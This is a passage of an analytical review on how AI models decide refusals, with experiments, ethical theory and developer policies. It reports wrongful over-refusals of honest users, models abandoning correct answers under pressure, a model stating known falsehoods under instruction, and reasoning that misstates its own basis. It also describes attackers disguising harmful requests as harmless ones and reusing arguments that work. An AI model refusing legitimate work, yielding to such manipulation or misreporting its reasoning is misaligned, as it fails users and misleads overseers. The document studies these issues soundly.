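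Existing results mainly show that arguments can cause both wrongful help and wrongful refusals. Reblitz-Richardson produced both by inserting arguments into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. But an argument may affect a model more when it appears in the model's own reasoning than when it comes from a user. When Bonnay and Enguehard objected, as a user would, that a taboo act harmed nobody, GPT-4 only slightly lowered its rating of how wrong the act was.

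A model also usually can't check a user's claim about their purpose. Reasoning can establish that a fraud investigator would have a legitimate use for the information, but not that the user is one. OpenAI has trained Astra to draw its line more cautiously with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This uses evidence from outside the conversation that reasoning about the request couldn't supply, but flagged users with honest purposes will presumably be refused more often.

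A learned refusal is probably harder to argue with than a reasoned one, because an argument has fewer reasoning steps to influence. This protects the model against bad arguments but also makes it wrongly refuse when the argument is good. The experiments are too few and too small to show whether giving in to bad arguments or rejecting good ones does more harm, and none of them compares good and bad arguments with reasoning on and off.

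### Insistence without reasons

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested pressure that contained no argument. They asked nine models 2,000 moral questions and 1,000 factual ones, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions, adding only a statement that experts, or most people, favoured the answer the model had not chosen.

The researchers compared how often such pressure corrected a wrong answer with how often it spoiled a right one:

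*A* = share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers abandoned

If *A* is well above 1, the model changes its answer more readily when the pressure is towards the right answer. GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong factual answers under pressure and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, so its *A* was about 3.3. A moral answer counts as right if it matches the label in an existing dataset. The table shows the averages for the nine models under the strongest pressure.

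| Questions and instructions | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, no reasoning requested | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral, no reasoning requested | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Moral, reason briefly first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Moral, judge independently of others | 16.3% | 17.2% |

On moral questions, the models gave in equally often whether the pressure was right or wrong. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from misleading pressure on moral matters, perhaps because they learned morality from people's opinions.

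That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels and it changes its answer 37% of the time when pressured, it will abandon 37% of its "right" answers and correct 37% of its "wrong" ones. *A* will then be 1 however the model handles moral pressure in general. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, so the questions or their two-answer format may not have measured these models' moral knowledge.

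How often the models gave way is more informative than the equal split. Deferring to experts may be reasonable for a model that has no view, but the models also abandoned 41% of the correct moral answers they had been highly confident in, compared with 19% of such factual answers. But confidence means less than usual when the answers match the labels no better than chance.

Asking for brief reasoning made the models abandon right moral answers more often on average, though the rate rose in six of the nine models and fell in three. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13% to 34%. Much of the average increase came from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which went from 12% to 91%. Without it, the average rose only from about 40% to 46%. Most of the nine were older models without training in long reasoning, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

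Kim and Flanigan looked at 500 chains of thought in which a model had given up a right answer under pressure. On moral questions, the pressure had distorted the reasoning itself in 82% of cases. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model then gave the wrong one. On factual questions, these figures were 63% and 35%. The models mostly wrote reasoning that led to the answer the user wanted, which resembles the way Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to a sum.

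Telling a model to judge independently made it abandon right moral answers less than half as often, but it also made it correct wrong ones half as often. A model that handled refusals this way would seldom give in to a persistent fraudster, but it would also seldom withdraw a mistaken refusal when an honest user objected.

The problem persists to some degree in newer models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's instructions to state things it knows are false when it judges that they would do little harm. The pressure apparently changes what the model says but not what it knows, whereas in most of Kim and Flanigan's moral cases the pressure had already shaped the reasoning.

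There is little evidence that reasoning makes a verdict steadier when a user simply insists on a different answer, and some evidence that brief reasoning makes it less steady. Verdicts given without reasoning aren't reliably steady either, since the models gave way on more than a third of moral questions when they wrote no reasoning. Firmness helps when the first verdict is good, but it preserves wrongful and justified refusals equally well.

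## Should refusals rest on fixed reactions or on reasoning?

A model can maintain a refusal under pressure and still be wrong, so developers need more than robustness scores to decide how it should make moral judgments. Philosophers have argued for decades about when people should trust their quick moral reactions, when they should stop and reason, and whether some acts are so bad that a decent person would not even consider them. But they were writing about people, who face their choices one at a time, while a language model faces similar choices in millions of conversations, some with people who are trying to trick it.

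### Quick reactions to familiar problems

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, and the manual mode is explicit reasoning, which is more flexible but less efficient. Greene thinks good moral judgment needs both.

*Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) discusses when people should switch from quick moral reactions to reasoning. It argues that a quick reaction is only as good as the information behind it, which can come from genes, culture or personal experience. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if none of these has prepared people for it, and writes that in such cases "it would be a cognitive miracle if we had reliably good moral instincts". He concludes that people should rely more on reasoning when they face unfamiliar problems. He also argues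 that this favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer had already argued that the brain-imaging research gives people grounds to discount their deontological intuitions but not their consequentialist ones. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replied that every such argument has one of two faults. Some make a bad inference, for example that a verdict is unreliable because it involves emotion. The better ones rely on a moral judgment about which features of a case matter, and the brain scans then add nothing to the argument. Suppose people reject pushing the stranger off the footbridge because pushing is up close and personal. This discredits their verdict only if closeness is morally irrelevant, which brain scans cannot show.

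Greene's later argument partly avoids this objection because it depends on where quick reactions get their information, not on which features of a case matter. But the argument is hard to apply without a clear test for which problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*.

Berker's point also applies to research on models. Showing that a refusal came from a learned association with the word "stolen" does not show that the refusal was wrong. We also have to judge that the word is a poor guide to whether helping would do harm. We make that judgment by considering who might use the word, including fraud investigators as well as thieves, rather than by reading the model's activations.

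If a developer followed Greene's advice, a model would immediately refuse an ordinary request for help with identity theft and reason about requests unlike anything in its training. But an attacker chooses what the model sees and can make a harmful request look like a familiar harmless one, such as a quiz for a colleague. The model may then never switch to reasoning in the cases that most need it.

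### Intuition as learning

Peter Railton has a higher opinion of intuition. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title plays on Haidt's, he argues that the emotional system learns from evidence. It predicts what will happen and how good or bad that would be, and corrects its predictions when events turn out differently. Unease can therefore carry information that a person can't put into words. On this view, people who condemn Julie and Mark without being able to say why may be responding to a real risk.

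Some of the evidence on human intuition supports Railton. Kahane points out that non-utilitarian verdicts depend on a complex mix of factors and are nothing like crude gut reactions. He and his colleagues also found that people's verdicts became more deontological after they took a drug that reduces the bodily arousal that goes with emotion. This would be surprising if deontological verdicts were just a product of that arousal.

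In a 2017 article, Greene accepts that people can learn good moral intuitions, but only from representative experience and from training that rewards the right things. Everyday life within a group tends to provide both, so intuitions give reasonably good advice about sharing and keeping promises. In disputes between groups with different values, training may just reinforce what each group already believes.

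These two conditions apply directly to models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's quick refusal to advertise bleach mixed with ammonia drew on useful information from its training. The models that Liu and colleagues trained learned to refuse harmless requests containing alarming words because their training included too few such requests.

Models also get less correction than Railton's account assumes people do. Someone who misjudges a friend usually finds out and adjusts. A deployed model that turns away a genuine fraud investigator gets no feedback that the refusal was a mistake, and the developer may never hear about it. Most of the correction has to happen in training, where a rater or a judge model labels refusals as right or wrong. The model's intuitions can then closely match those labels and still be wrong about the world.

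### Firm rules chosen by reasoning

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, divided moral thought differently in *Moral Thinking* (1981), into an intuitive level and a critical level. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel strongly about them. At the critical level, they choose those principles by asking what would happen if people generally accepted them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about every act. Real people lack the time and information for this, and they easily persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. They usually do better by sticking to good principles, though they also need critical thinking when those principles conflict.

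Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, reaches a similar conclusion from Greene's own work. Even if utilitarian reasoning is the best way to find the correct moral standard, people may meet that standard better in their personal lives by following their intuitions, which solve many small problems of cooperation.

Hare's theory suits AI developers well, because they can do much of the critical thinking before a model meets any users. They can also think about a whole population of requests at once. Suppose a developer must decide whether a model may make exceptions to a rule when a user gives a strong argument. Let *g* be the share of such arguments that are actually good, *a* the chance that the model accepts a good one, and *b* the chance that it accepts a bad one. If a justified exception does an amount of good *B*, and an unjustified one does an amount of harm *H*,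 allowing exceptions is worthwhile when

*g* × *a* × *B* > (1 − *g*) × *b* × *H*

If a million users argue that a model should help them work with a dangerous pathogen, and only 100 of them have a good case, even a model that rejects 99% of the bad arguments will accept 9,999 of them. If it also accepts 90% of the good arguments, it will make 90 justified exceptions. For the exceptions to do more good than harm overall, each justified one would have to do more than 111 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. With a pathogen, the harm from an unjustified exception is far more likely to exceed the good from a justified one, so a fixed refusal is better.

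Now suppose that a million people ask the same model how a common scam works, and 950,000 of them are honest. At the same two rates, the model helps 855,000 honest people and 500 dishonest ones. A fixed refusal would turn away all 950,000 honest people. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably want fixed refusals on one subject and judgment on another, even though the model reasons equally well about both.

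The calculation also assumes that each bad argument has the same small chance of success, which is too optimistic. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an argument that works once will often work again, and people can share it. A human official who falls for a bad argument makes one mistake, while a model might repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The case for firm rules is therefore stronger for a model than for the people Hare had in mind.

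### Acts that nobody should weigh

Hare justifies a firm rule by the good results of following it. G. E. M. Anscombe thought some acts were ruled out whatever the consequences. Her example in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the essay that introduced the word "consequentialism", is having a court execute someone known to be innocent. She does not want to argue with a person who thinks in advance that this might be an option, because "he shows a corrupt mind".

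Bernard Williams wrote in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that a person may find some acts unthinkable and regard it as dishonourable even to consider them as options. He later described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man has to reason that morality permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". But Williams did not think moral prohibitions were absolute. In his best-known example, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, and objected mainly to how easy utilitarians find the question.

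On Anscombe's view, a model that writes several paragraphs weighing the benefits of a nerve agent against its victims has gone wrong even if it then refuses. It is unclear whether a chain of thought can show bad character the way a person's thoughts can. But there is a practical reason to agree with her, since a bad argument in a model's reasoning can lead it to help when it would otherwise have refused.

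A model with an absolute limit still has to recognise when a request falls under it, which can take a good deal of thought. A question about how a toxin enters cells may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. The model can reason about which of these is likely without considering whether an attack might be justified. The limit protects the model from arguments for making an exception, but gives little protection from arguments that the limit doesn't apply. An attacker who can't persuade a model to help make a weapon may persuade it that no weapon is involved.

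A model can also apply a fixed limit through reasoning rather than intuition. A model trained with deliberative alignment can recall a rule in its chain of thought, decide that the request falls under it and refuse, without reconsidering the rule. Developers therefore have to decide separately how firm a limit should be and how much a model should reason before applying it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

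Anthropic relies mostly on Claude's judgment, with a short list of absolute limits. In January 2026, it published the current long form of its constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written, and to act well where such a rule would fail. Most of the document therefore describes considerations for Claude to weigh.

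When Anthropic introduced the constitution, it acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, more transparent and easier to test. But models can also apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, or follow them too rigidly. Anthropic therefore reserves what it calls hard constraints for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It explains its reasons even for these, hoping that Claude will agree with them.

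Claude should not weigh a hard constraint against other considerations. If it encounters a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, including an argument it thought of itself, it can grant that the argument is interesting and plausible but should still decline. Anthropic's reason for choosing these limits, that mistakes would do so much harm, resembles Hare's justification, but Anthropic asks Claude to hold them roughly as Anscombe would want.

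The hard constraints cover only flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing something forbidden. Anthropic leaves uncertain cases to judgment, including many in which an attacker has disguised the request. For these, Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best for the whole group. This exercise resembles Hare's critical thinking, except that Claude does it during the conversation. Some requests deserve a refusal even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

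Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives more weight to instructions and to who has the authority to issue them. OpenAI says benefiting humanity is its own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

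OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines that apply wherever its models are used. The models should never help anyone commit the most severe harms, including terrorism, child abuse and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level of the chain of command. Users therefore have no authority to lift a red line, which makes the quality of their arguments largely irrelevant. Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude that an argument can be plausible and still not be a reason to act.

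The revised Spec also calls for more judgment within these limits. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The revision groups the guidance under five values. One is minimising harm, which for a model means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

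OpenAI also limits how far a model should act on its own view of what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will think later as the user's decision. In this case the user would make Greene's switch to manual mode, with the model's help.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the revision widened this difference. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, this is a problem for any developer who relies on judgment, because a model that has practised only on easy examples may learn to repeat the Spec's language without learning how to choose when two of its values conflict.

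Both companies also run filters alongside their models. These are fixed reactions in the plainest sense, since no user can argue with them.

### Do models reason well enough about ethics?

Leaving difficult refusals to a model's judgment makes sense only if the model is good at moral reasoning. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *MoReBench* by grading models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a rubric in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover, typically between 10 and 30, and weighted them by importance. Another model then judged whether each answer covered each point. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75%.

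Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks, since the philosophers wrote rubrics and the models wrote essays. A rubric that lists everything worth looking for will include more than a model fits into one essay. Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same judge check how much of the philosophers' rubrics appeared in them. The table compares the results with the scores for the models' essays.

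| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Essay score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three larger models captured between 83.6% and 89% of what the philosophers had listed, so their essays understated what they knew. But Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the test barely separates these models, it probably measures how well they know the usual considerations more than how well they can use them. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a rubric shows a model's knowledge, and that organising that knowledge into a sound answer is a different ability.

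Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the philosophers'. Across 11 models and another set of 100 dilemmas, chosen to favour the philosophers, they found 5,748 points unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the philosophers. About four fifths of the difference came from points about practical wisdom, framing and humility, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The two sides were nearly level on consequences and harm, with 878 points from the models and 917 from the philosophers. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

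Their last argument is that the philosophers' criteria were often too demanding. The rubric instructions called for points that most good answers would include, but many criteria combined several demands or required a particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of them to be more general, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of this increase was inevitable, since more general criteria are easier to meet. The rewritten test also ranks the models oddly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4 at 89.9% and above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%. Small models may be this good at structured moral analysis, or the new criteria may be too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Grading philosophers' essays on the same dilemmas would help settle this, but nobody has done so. Without that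 comparison, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, a score of 60% could be better or worse than a human expert's.

Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original scores were too pessimistic, but they do not claim to have shown that models are morally competent. Moral performance requires only acceptable answers, while moral competence requires the model to give them because it has recognised the morally relevant considerations and responded to them. Haas and colleagues argue in *Nature* (2026) that current tests show at most moral performance. A model could list every consideration about patient confidentiality because it was trained on many essays on the subject, and then decide a real case on some other basis. The models that Freedman and Toni tested often named a reason that was not the main influence on their choice.

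The difference matters more for refusals than when a developer only wants good answers to familiar questions. A model can answer familiar questions well without competence, but some users will look for situations in which the usual answer is wrong.

Rubrics also test models under favourable conditions, because the prompt sets out the dilemma clearly and makes clear that a moral analysis is wanted. Without such a cue, a model can overlook the moral stakes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the farm experiments. Zhu and Lazar also cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Someone trying to talk a model out of a refusal can add such context.
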